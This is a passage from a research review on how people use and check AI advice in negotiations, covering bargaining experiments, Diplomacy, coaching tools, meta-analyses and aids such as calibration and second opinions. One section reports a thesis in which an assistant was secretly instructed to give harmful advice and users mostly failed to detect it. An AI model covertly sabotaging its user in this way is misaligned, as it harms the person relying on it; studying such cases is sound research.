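| Offers for which players used the AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Change in group surplus | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Joint surplus per accepted trade, AI-assisted offers | $3.20 | $2.90 | $3.29 |
| Joint surplus per accepted trade, manual offers | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

Group surplus here means the joint surplus a group achieved as a share of the largest possible. The baseline of 0.537 came from 72 groups without AI in an earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). Access to the adviser barely changed this figure, while access to the delegate raised it to about 0.62. Yet more than twice as many players preferred the adviser as preferred the delegate. One player who preferred the adviser explained, "I also like that I still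 have full control." Another 21% of players wanted no AI.

The delegate's gain is uncertain. On its own, the comparison has a p-value of 0.033, which meets the usual standard of 0.05. But Zhu and colleagues made three such comparisons, which makes a false positive more likely, and after they corrected for this the p-value was 0.10. The baseline players were different people who played at a different time, though they used the same interface and earned the same rates. Comparing adviser and delegate games directly would avoid this problem, because the same 81 groups played all three modes, but the tests of group surplus compare each mode only with the old baseline.

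The estimate for individual players is weaker still. Access to the delegate raised a player's own scaled surplus by 0.028, from a baseline of 0.179 (p = 0.067 before correction). Only 64.6% of players used the delegate for any offer, so Zhu and colleagues also divide 0.028 by 0.646 to estimate a gain of 0.043 for those who did. This assumes that players who never used the delegate gained nothing from it, which is doubtful in a group game because one player's better offers can also benefit the others.

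### The human filter

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the modes to a "human filter". A delegate's offer reaches the other players unchanged, but a player may not ask for an adviser's suggestion, or may shrink or discard it. AI-assisted offers were bolder, at about 12 or 13 chips compared with about 10 for offers that players made by hand.

In adviser games, players made 45% of their offers without asking for a suggestion. When they did ask, they submitted the suggestion unchanged 71% of the time and edited it 29% of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger. The coach had less influence. Only 30.5% of players changed a drafted offer after its feedback, and they stuck to their decision to accept or reject someone else's offer 96% of the time.

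However, the values of the trades fit this explanation poorly. Adviser and delegate games had about the same number of accepted trades that began with AI help (158 and 160), and these were worth nearly the same on average. Multiplying the number of trades by their average value gives a total joint surplus of about $952 in adviser games and $1,126 in delegate games. Trades that players proposed by hand account for about $158 of the $175 difference.

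Editing changed the size of a trade by only 0.58 chips on average, which is too little to explain much. Players also used the adviser for more of their offers than the delegate, so the explanation cannot be that they ignored the adviser more.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bold offers improved the trades people later made by hand. But accepted AI-assisted trades were just as common in adviser games and did not have this effect. The researchers acknowledge that good bargainers may instead have chosen to play by hand when the only alternative was to give up control. If so, the delegate may have raised the total by taking over from weaker players while stronger ones kept playing by hand. Chance may also have contributed. We cannot tell from the experiment which of these explanations is right, because players chose when to use the AI.

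### Whether the overrides were a mistake

Players who overrode the AI had little reason to think it played better than they did. The instructions deliberately left out how well it played. Each turn lasted 60 seconds, and the model took more than ten seconds to answer, which left players less time to study its recommendation. Players could see whether their own offers succeeded, but never what the suggestions they rejected would have earned.

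The AI's lead was also modest. In simulation, groups of three AI agents achieved an average of 0.595 of the possible surplus, compared with 0.537 for groups of people. Because the agents were bargaining with one another, this average doesn't show that a given suggestion would have helped a player who faced two people.

A player's interests also differ from the group's. In adviser games, AI-assisted trades created 52 cents more joint surplus than manual ones, but some of that surplus went to the other party. Players who used the AI for more of their offers did not earn significantly more. In delegate games, players who never used the AI for an offer had an average scaled surplus of 0.218, slightly above the 0.201 of those who did, though this may again be because stronger players made their own offers.

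In adviser games, players used the AI selectively, for 55% of their offers but only 29% of their replies to other people's offers. This is sensible, because a player knows what the chips are worth to her and can quickly evaluate an incoming offer, but to make a good offer she has to guess what they are worth to someone else.

Zhu and colleagues lean towards attributing the players' preferences to algorithm aversion, since people tend to accept an algorithm's help more readily when they can modify it. They also defend the players' caution, arguing that a modest, even trade can signal good faith. A reputation for good faith is of little use to anonymous players who meet for three short games, though it would help a supplier who expects to deal with the same buyer for ten years. On this evidence, overriding an untested adviser was reasonable. Doing so may have left the group worse off, but there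 is no clear sign that it hurt the individual player.

### Advice that players saw but did not accept

The chip game allowed no real conversation, but players of the board game Diplomacy spend most of their time negotiating. Seven players compete for territory, writing their moves in secret and revealing them at the same time. A player who needs an ally's support has to arrange it beforehand and can't be sure the ally will keep the promise.

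*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, describes an adviser called PHOLUS, built from CICERO, an AI system that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary language. Across twelve games of about three hours each, 41 people played against one another and CICERO. On each turn, the software randomly assigned each player to receive suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. The players included novices, who had never played and did not know the rules, and veterans, who came from online Diplomacy sites and tournaments.

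| | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Players rejected most of the advice but still seemed to do better with it. Gu and colleagues modelled how many supply centres, the territories that count as points, a player gained or lost on each turn, allowing for the player's experience, the power they were playing and the stage of the game. Receiving no advice had a coefficient of about −0.05, or one fewer supply centre every twenty turns. The coefficient was negative for messages alone, slightly positive for suggested moves alone, and largest for the two together. Novices received both kinds of advice in five games and finished four of them with more supply centres than they started with.

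Unaccepted advice may help partly because a player can still use some of it. In one game, the player for Austria planned an ambitious opening that relied on Italy and Russia to cooperate. PHOLUS suggested a defensive one. The player did neither, allying with Italy against Turkey but keeping a unit in Vienna in case Russia attacked. The software would not record this as accepted advice, but the suggestion had apparently drawn the player's attention to a danger.

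Players reworded messages in the same way. When PHOLUS suggested the message "bounce in Galicia again?", one player made the same request in a full sentence. Suggested moves can also help a novice negotiate, because someone who has just seen a strong plan knows which neighbour to approach and what to ask for.

Acceptance rates may also understate this influence because PHOLUS recalculated its advice every time a player sent a message. A single turn could therefore produce several sets of moves, and a player could use at most one of them. A more direct comparison found that novices' moves matched 80% of the suggested ones on average at the start of a turn. By the end, after they had talked to other players, the match had fallen by ten percentage points. But PHOLUS also took into account the moves a player had already entered, so some of the match may come from PHOLUS adapting its advice to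 the player's moves.

Advice may help players even when they don't accept it, but the evidence is not firm. Twelve games is a small sample, and the turns within a game depend on one another, so coefficients this small could easily be due to chance. Advice from one turn may also have helped a player on later turns without advice, which would hide part of the benefit.

Players may have shown good judgement in accepting few of the suggested messages. Earlier research had found that CICERO's moves were close to the best available but that people still communicated better. PHOLUS sometimes recommended hostile moves against a power the player wanted as an ally, and players reported that its messages worked for short, simple exchanges but not for specific plans. Novices relied more on the advice about moves, which was probably the better kind. Some veterans said that the suggested moves often matched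 their own, so their low acceptance rate need not mean that they disagreed.

### Executives with an hour to prepare

The most impressive figures come from *When AI Joins the Table*, Rana's study of 120 senior executives taking advanced negotiation courses at business schools between May and November 2024. The executives bargained over the sale of a collection of specialised law books from one law firm to another, a case with several issues on which the parties could trade. Either the buyer, the seller, both or neither had an LLM, and Rana ran each condition 15 times.

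The study gave people much more time with the advice than the chip game did. Training in how to use an LLM for negotiation took two and a half hours. Participants then had an hour to prepare and 35 minutes to bargain, with one three-minute break when those with an LLM could consult it again.

When only one side had an LLM, buyers with it did 48.2% better than their counterparts, and sellers with it did 40.6% better. When both sides had one, joint gains were 84.4% higher than when neither did, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2%. Rana also reports 28.7% more information sharing and 58.5% more development of creative solutions.

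The one-sided figures are ambiguous because "counterparts" could mean the opposing negotiators or other buyers without an LLM. If it means the opposing negotiators, the 48.2% advantage could come entirely from dividing the same surplus unequally. In the sale of the printing press, dividing the €15,000 surplus into about €8,960 and €6,040 would give one side 48% more than the other, but only 19% more than an equal split. If it means other buyers without an LLM, the benefit is much larger.

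With 15 negotiations in each condition, a few unusual deals could also shift an average considerably, and the summary includes no margins of error. The LLM came with instructions to use particular prompting strategies, so the results do not isolate the effect of the advice itself.

Rana published these results as the description of a dataset in an online repository, not in a peer-reviewed paper. He also has a commercial interest in the subject. On the podcast page NegoAI's *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, he promotes the findings alongside the AI workflow systems he developed for sales and procurement teams. Neither fact makes the numbers wrong, but an 84% increase in joint gains needs independent replication before a negotiator relies on it.

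Even a much smaller effect would contrast with the chip game, where group surplus rose by about 1% with the adviser. Rana's executives had time to question the LLM, discard what did not fit and plan how to use the rest. They also faced a case in which a new idea could create value. An adviser may be more useful during preparation than in the middle of a turn, but no experiment has varied the timing while holding the negotiation constant.

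### A coach that lost to a handbook

The preprint *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) studies only preparation. It tests Trucey, an AI coach for employees who want to ask their boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. Trucey asks about the situation and the boss's personality, gives advice a little at a time and then plays the boss in a rehearsal. In a preregistered experiment, 134 people used Trucey, 66 used ordinary ChatGPT and 67 read a handbook based on the same negotiation theory.

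None of the 267 participants then negotiated with anyone. They answered questionnaires before and after, so the results measure only how prepared they felt. On a five-point scale, fear of negotiating fell by 0.19 points with Trucey and 0.10 with the handbook, but rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT. The difference between Trucey and ChatGPT is 0.27 standard deviations. Duddu and colleagues treat it as significant, but their test statistic of −1.8 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07.

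The handbook did better on the other main measures. Its readers' sense of empowerment, which includes how competent and influential they felt, rose by 0.26 points, compared with 0.04 for users of either AI system. The handbook also scored higher than Trucey for ease of use, at 80 out of 100 against 74. All three groups became more willing to start a negotiation, with no significant difference between them.

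Interviews with fifteen other people suggested why. They liked being able to see all of the handbook's advice and return to any part of it, whereas the AI's advice came in fragments. In a later poster, *AI-Mediated Negotiation*, Duddu, Parekh and colleagues (2026) argue that people prepare by moving back and forth between concerns, which a conversation makes difficult. They recommend giving users an overview first, then a conversation about the parts they choose, and a rehearsal last. They did not measure mental effort directly, and most of the people they interviewed were early in technology careers.

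*Not My Truce* (Duddu, 2026) points out that the comparison was not perfectly matched, because the handbook treated salary as part of career advancement while Trucey had a separate scenario for a raise. Still, the result should make us cautious about crediting AI with any benefit that people would get from an hour of ordinary preparation. It also doesn't show whether the advice was good, since someone who has rehearsed with an agreeable simulated boss may be calmer without knowing any more about what the real one will accept.

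### An assistant that worked against its user

Voo (2025) tested what happens when an AI adviser is hostile in *Agentic AI and its Roles in Corporate Negotiations*, a master's thesis at the University of Groningen. Forty-three people took part in a simulated corporate negotiation using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some negotiated directly with the AI, which played a senior human-resources manager. The rest negotiated in pairs, with one person using a supportive assistant and the other using one secretly instructed to give harmful advice.

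People with the undermining assistant were significantly less successful, and their conversations with it were less efficient. According to the thesis's abstract, they "consistently failed to detect AI deception", though the claim in the introduction is weaker, that they often failed to.

This finding probably rests on about ten people. The thesis reports that 95.7% of those who negotiated with the AI directly reached agreement, which fits 22 out of 23. That would leave 20 people in ten pairs, with one undermined user in each. Even if none of those ten users noticed, the true detection rate could plausibly be as high as one in four. The thesis therefore shows that such an assistant can go unnoticed, but the sample is too small to estimate how often it would.

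The result agrees with much larger experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people who received bad advice often thought it was an honest mistake. A user who accepts a low salary on an assistant's advice may also blame the employer's budget or her own nerves.

However, a user who fails to detect sabotage may still reject an obviously foolish suggestion, even if she trusts her assistant.

### People with AI against the better of the two

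Most studies of AI advice compare people who have it with people who don't. A stricter test also compares people who have the advice with the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made both comparisons in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a preregistered meta-analysis published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

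On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The average conceals a large difference between cases. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for different tasks:

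| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one presumably could not tell when the AI had misjudged one either. If this holds in bargaining, a negotiator would improve on an AI system's advice about her own industry but might worsen its advice about customs law she doesn't know.

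This evidence is now largely historical, because the experiments mostly used older systems that classified or predicted. *AutoAnalysis*, a preprint by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the exercise for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. It found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results could support the second comparison. AI agents carried out the review, and the researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage, so the underlying data may contain mistakes.

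Neither average applies directly to negotiation. As Zhu and colleagues note, most research on people and AI has one person working with one system, often on questions with verifiable answers. In the chip game, AI agents bargaining with each other scored 0.595, higher than people bargaining with each other and higher than groups with an adviser, which scored 0.543. That resembles the pattern in the meta-analyses, but the agents' score did not come from bargaining with people.

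"The better of the two" is also not always available. A humanitarian organisation can't send an LLM to a checkpoint in place of its negotiator, and a company may not want to let one sign a contract. For such organisations, the comparison with people alone is more useful, and it is much more favourable to AI.

### Whether people followed the right advice

None of these experiments reports whether people followed good advice more often than bad. Guo and colleagues distinguish how much people rely on advice from whether they rely on it at the right times, and acceptance rates show only the first. When players in the chip game asked the adviser for an offer, they edited 29% of its suggestions. Whether the "human filter" helped or hurt depends on whether the edited suggestions were mostly bad or mostly good.

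The researchers knew every player's private values in the chip game, so they could have calculated what each suggestion would be worth to the player if accepted, and whether the player's edits raised or lowered its value. Their comparison of trades instead combines edited and unedited suggestions, and includes only the offers that another player accepted.

In Diplomacy, players can't check advice against a known correct answer, because the value of a move depends on the moves everyone else reveals at the same time. In one game, Italy had just taken Warsaw from Russia, and PHOLUS suggested messages to deflect Russia's complaints. Italy's player ignored the suggestions, asked Turkey for military support and held the city. Rejecting the advice was apparently right, but nobody can know what the suggested messages would have achieved.

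Rana's executives and Trucey's users each produced one overall result, which doesn't show how they treated individual suggestions. Someone may get a better deal by following everything an LLM recommends or by rejecting the worst third of its suggestions. Voo varied the quality of the assistant. Comparing how often people followed the supportive assistant and the undermining one would come closest to showing how they treated its suggestions, but the thesis's main findings concern agreement, efficiency and detection.

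A proper test would also need to establish what people would have done without the advice. The chip game allowed for this by having players draft their offer before they saw any feedback from the coach. About three in ten then changed their offer, but there is no figure for how many of those changes were improvements.

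## Experiments on ways to help people check AI advice

The chip game's coach commented on an offer only after the player had drafted it. Researchers have tested this and other ways to help people notice wrong advice, mostly with quiz questions or office tasks, where the researchers can know which advice is wrong. A useful aid has to help people tell good advice from bad, not just make them suspicious of all of it.

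### Writing down an estimate first

The easiest aid is for the negotiator to write down her own answer before she reads the AI system's. Suppose the seller of the printing press notes that the buyer will probably pay at most €60,000, and the system then estimates €80,000. She can see that the estimates differ by €20,000 and look for evidence of which is closer. She should leave her figure out of her question so that the system cannot simply repeat it.

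If she doesn't know the answer, she should write that down too. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers by about 16 percentage points. It also made people much more confident, although their accuracy fell by about 18 points. Higher stakes did not significantly change the effect on "I don't know" answers or on accuracy.

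Writing an answer first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make a person stop and think before accepting advice. In an influential 2021 test by Buçinca and colleagues, these steps reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026).

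Later results are less encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. Everyone answered alone first, then saw an LLM's advice in one of three altered forms: with a disclaimer, with uncertain passages highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. These changes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Answering alone first was not enough to ensure appropriate reliance, but the experiment cannot show how much it helped because everyone did it.

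Even specialists who write down their own estimates move their final answers towards the advice they receive. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates from tissue images on their own and with an AI system's figure. With the AI, they settled roughly halfway between its figure and their own, whether or not the AI's was better. The effect appeared stronger under time pressure, when a negotiator is most likely to need the advice.

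Ghosh and colleagues tested exercises that people do after receiving AI advice. They had 214 people review an AI system's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants first rated whether the work was ready to use. One group then identified the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan, another considered what would happen if a critical step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

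The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often and the "what if" group most often, a significant difference. But no group's overreliance differed significantly from the control group's. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks reversed the result, giving the assumptions group less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback. It also reversed the ranking of the tasks, so people seemed more accurate when the plan contained an error. Perhaps the researchers coded right and wrong answers the opposite way round in the model, in which case its results would favour the assumptions exercise. Until they explain the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence for any of the devices.

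The exercises did not significantly increase participants' overall workload, although one interviewee said the "what if" questions "interrupted my thought process". People rated the two exercises together as the most helpful, but the accuracy results do not support this rating. In twelve separate interviews, Ghosh and colleagues saw people return to source documents that they had skipped or barely read. Going back to the sources may be the most useful effect for a negotiator, because her notes from the last session are evidence that did not come from the adviser.

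Forcing devices may also be least helpful to the people who need them most. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such devices failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed especially among participants who scored low on need for cognition.

Among the bargaining experiments, the chip game's coach comes closest to this aid, but its effect on the quality of players' offers is unknown.

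### Explanations that make an answer easier to verify

People can also ask the AI system for its reasons. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. The explanation need not describe how the system reached its answer.

Their main example is a maze. The user has to decide whether an AI system is right that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, she must solve the maze herself, trust the system or ignore it. If the system draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. But a faulty path would not prove that the maze has no solution. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit is little help, because she needs to compare it with the shortest paths to the other two.

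A seller can read clause 14 of a contract to check an AI system's claim that the clause lets the buyer cancel if delivery is more than thirty days late. If the claim is that nothing in the contract lets the buyer cancel, no single quotation can prove it, and she has to read the whole document or ask a lawyer to. Even a correct quotation may mislead her if a later amendment changed the clause.

Suppose an AI system predicts that a buyer will pay extra for quick delivery because he is about to open a second plant. As evidence, it cites the three times he asked about delivery dates. The seller can confirm from her notes that he asked, but the conclusion may still be wrong. He may have asked because his last supplier was late, or because he wanted to seem eager before demanding a discount.

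Fok and Weld call this problem "plausible but wrong". In their example, an AI system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. A user who notices the bad reasoning may reject a correct answer, and even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the problem herself.

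To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough to produce the result without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published, and the tasks also differed in other ways. *AI Watchdog* summarises more direct evidence from five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

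An explanation that doesn't save that effort may change only how much people rely on the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Splitting up the advice or explaining it in words changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect.

Easy verification can make even a poor adviser useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI system that is right only 10% of the time, but whose answers she can verify perfectly. She accepts its answer when it is right and otherwise solves the problem herself, so her expected accuracy is:

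0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

A negotiator could use an AI system in this way to search a long contract for overlooked rights. Most of its suggestions might be useless, but she could dismiss each of those by reading one clause. Checking them all would take time, and she would need to know enough contract law to recognise a right.

The adviser in the chip game gave a reason with each recommendation, but the researchers did not compare it with an adviser that gave none. The experiment therefore does not show whether the reasons helped players bargain.

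### Stated confidence

A negotiator can also ask the AI system how sure it is. This takes one line of typing, but the answer is useful only if the system's stated confidence is related to its accuracy.

Moore (2026) gave 11 LLMs a range of reasoning tasks in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On average, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy. They were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. A negotiator should therefore be most cautious when an AI reports high confidence on a hard question, and questions about the other side's private limit are among the hardest she can ask.

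*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found large differences between models when it scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, on which lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367, and two models beat the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally did better, but newer models were not always better than older ones. The test was small, and its figures do not measure calibration alone, because the Brier score also rewards a model for knowing more answers. Still, a negotiator who has learned to trust one system's percentages should not assume she can trust those of another system, or of the next version.

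An AI system's overconfidence can lead the developer to skip a worthwhile check. In the land example, when a "high" report is right 80% of the time, the agent's check is worth €1,750. If the AI system puts that figure at 95% and the developer believes it, the check seems to be worth only about €490, so she refuses to pay the agent's €1,000 fee. She then offers about €89,500 and gains €6,090 on average, compared with the €7,000 she would have gained after paying for the check.

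Users often see no percentage and have to judge the system's confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well users do this. They gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and short trivia questions to a version of GPT-4o. For each answer, they calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible replies. In all, 301 people, who did not see the internal confidence, then each read the models' answers to forty questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

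The researchers compared people with the models by taking pairs of one right and one wrong answer and counting how often the right one received higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs. People who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer higher confidence in only 59% or 60%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

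People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of the models' internal confidence, so the two models were right only about half the time. Users accustomed to better performance would expect more. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

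Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. The explanations described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people's confidence closely followed this wording. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones had 34, and the briefest, which gave only the answer and how sure the model was, had about 9. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at judging whether the answer was right. They picked out the right answer in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with the briefest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

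A negotiator who asks an AI what the buyer will pay may therefore trust a page of analysis more than a single line, even if the page contains no further evidence. She can guard against this by asking first for the answer and the AI's confidence in it as a percentage, then reading the analysis. The percentage will still be imperfect, because earlier research reviewed by Steyvers and colleagues found that models' stated confidence is less accurate than their internal probabilities.

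When explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence to match the model's internal confidence, people became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But ordinary users can't make this change, because it requires access to the model's internal probabilities. The models tested are several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

None of these experiments involved bargaining. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to interpret an adviser's confidence, but their participants had fifty trials with immediate feedback. A negotiator could record the system's percentages on tariffs and delivery times and compare them with what happened, but she could rarely check its estimates of what counterparts would pay in this way.

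### A second opinion from another model

Asking a second AI system takes a few minutes and is most useful if the two systems make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They compared every pair of models in two sets of multiple-choice results, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

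In the first set, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, where most questions had more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. After allowing for accuracy and other characteristics, models from the same company shared more errors, but only by about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

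These percentages do not mean that 60% of agreements are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, and 12 of the questions are ones they both get wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 12, the results are roughly as follows.

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 72 |
| One right, one wrong | 16 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 5 |
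| Both wrong, same answer | 7 |

A negotiator who looks up the answer whenever the models disagree has to check 21 questions. She catches 13 of the first model's 20 errors and misses seven. If the models had chosen their wrong answers at random from three options, she would have missed only four. If the questions had been yes-or-no, she would have missed all 12 that both models got wrong, because two wrong models must then give the same answer.

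Asking the same model again is much less useful. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) tested models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing computer code. Errors in repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers hardly improved the results. Switching to another company's model may not solve the problem either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

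The problem can be worse in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A negotiator with a question about Colombian law would therefore do better to read the statute when even one model disagrees than to accept the majority answer.

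Agreement among AI models is sometimes strong evidence that their answer is right. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models agreed on a wrong answer to only six of 198 science problems, and closer inspection reduced that to four. In each of the four, the models had relied on the same convention or assumption, such as reporting a chemical quantity per mole. Similarly, several models advising on a contract might all count a thirty-day payment period from the invoice when the parties meant from delivery. A negotiator could find that error by checking her notes, but not by asking another model.

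People can also misuse a second opinion. In the question-answering game in *AI, Take the Wheel*, when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer and another gave the right answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall. A negotiator who keeps asking different systems until one supports her view may end up worse off than if she had asked only one.

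These tests used questions with known answers, not negotiations. In a negotiation, two systems will often lack the same information about the other side, so their agreement on what a buyer can pay adds little evidence. Getting a second opinion also means giving another company the details of the deal, which may be confidential.

### A display of what the other side may accept

In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested an aid during actual bargaining. Thirty-two people playing tenants negotiated a lease with GPT-4 as the landlord. They discussed one, three, five or seven issues at a time, such as rent, the deposit and whether the rent included utilities. Each issue had seven options, worth different numbers of points to each side, and participants saw only their own points. They could earn a bonus for doing well.

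Everyone negotiated four leases without help, then four with a display. Its main part was a grid with a row for each issue and a column for each option. Options were green if the landlord seemed likely to accept them and they were good enough for the tenant, and the most promising were a brighter green. A bar below the grid showed how close the two sides were to agreement and whom the likely terms favoured.

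The display used Bayesian updating, a method of revising probabilities as new evidence arrives. At the start, all seven options on an issue are equally likely. When a consistent landlord proposes option 4, the program multiplies that option's probability by 0.8, those of options 3 and 5 by 0.4, and the others by 0.1. It then rescales them to total 100%. Option 4 now has a probability of 40%, its two neighbours 20% each and the remaining four 5% each. If the landlord proposes option 4 again, the figures become 64%, 16% and 1%. The full program also gives less weight to erratic offers and to options outside the range the landlord has proposed.

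Without the display, tenants earned about the same share of the available points with three issues as with one, but their share fell sharply at five issues and again at seven. With the display, their share did not decline significantly. Agreements reached with the display were also closer to terms that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. The gain was 12.4 points at seven issues, 8.9 at five, 5.5 at three and almost nothing at one. People using the display needed fewer turns and reported less mental effort.

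The main weakness is that the display always came second. By then, every participant had negotiated four leases with the same AI landlord and may have learned how it behaved. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people who had used the display could not forget what it taught them. But practice could produce the same pattern if it also helped most in the hardest negotiations. A group that negotiated all eight leases without the display would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the display. The three-issue limit is also approximate, because the researchers did not test four issues.

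The display's effect on the length of the talks is unclear, because they were substantially shorter according to the results section but longer according to the discussion. The display took considerable work to set up, since the researchers had to list every option and its value to the tenant in advance. A company could do this for a standard supply contract more easily than a diplomat could for a ceasefire.

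The display is itself advice about the other side, and it can be wrong. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai set the weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 from pilot tests and their own judgement, so the percentages are not calibrated estimates of what a landlord will accept. The method also treats each offer as evidence of what the landlord would accept, so a human landlord who repeated a high rent as a bluff would make the display show a higher percentage for the wrong figure. The AI landlord in the experiment had instructions to maximise its points and behaved consistently, which made its offers easier to interpret.

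The display could help people detect bad advice, although the experiment did not test this because the AI was their opponent rather than their adviser. If an AI adviser claims that the landlord will never include utilities, the tenant can check the record of offers to see whether the landlord has already changed his position on utilities.

### Which advice each aid can test

The table matches these results to the four kinds of advice. Some matches are inferences, because most of the experiments did not use negotiation advice.

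| Aid | Facts | The other side's position | Recommended moves | Draft text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | Useful if she knows the subject | Reveals a disagreement but does not settle it | Lets her compare the move with her own plan | Useful if she first lists the agreed terms |
| Explanation | Strong if it cites a source she can open | Can confirm what was said, not why | Can test the facts behind the move | Strong if it links each clause to her notes |
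| Stated confidence | Useful with a record of past accuracy | Weak, because true limits rarely come to light | Weak, because she never sees the alternative | Little use |
| Second model | Catches errors the models do not share | Weak if both lack the same information | May suggest other moves | May find omissions |
| Display of offers | Not designed for this | Useful if the offers are sincere | Helps compare packages with several issues | Not designed for this |

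## Interviews and surveys: how working negotiators check AI advice

Negotiators interviewed by researchers say they check AI advice much as they have long checked rumours, briefings and one another's analysis, by comparing it with what they know of the case and asking colleagues. The fullest accounts come from two studies of humanitarian negotiators in 2024. They describe an early stage, when people in the field had begun experimenting with ChatGPT without specialised tools or much guidance.

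Humanitarian negotiators bargain with governments, armed groups and local officials for access to people who need aid. They call this work frontline negotiation. They are usually unarmed and often the weaker party, and a mistake can get people killed. One participant had lost 22 colleagues to violence over several decades.

### Who took part

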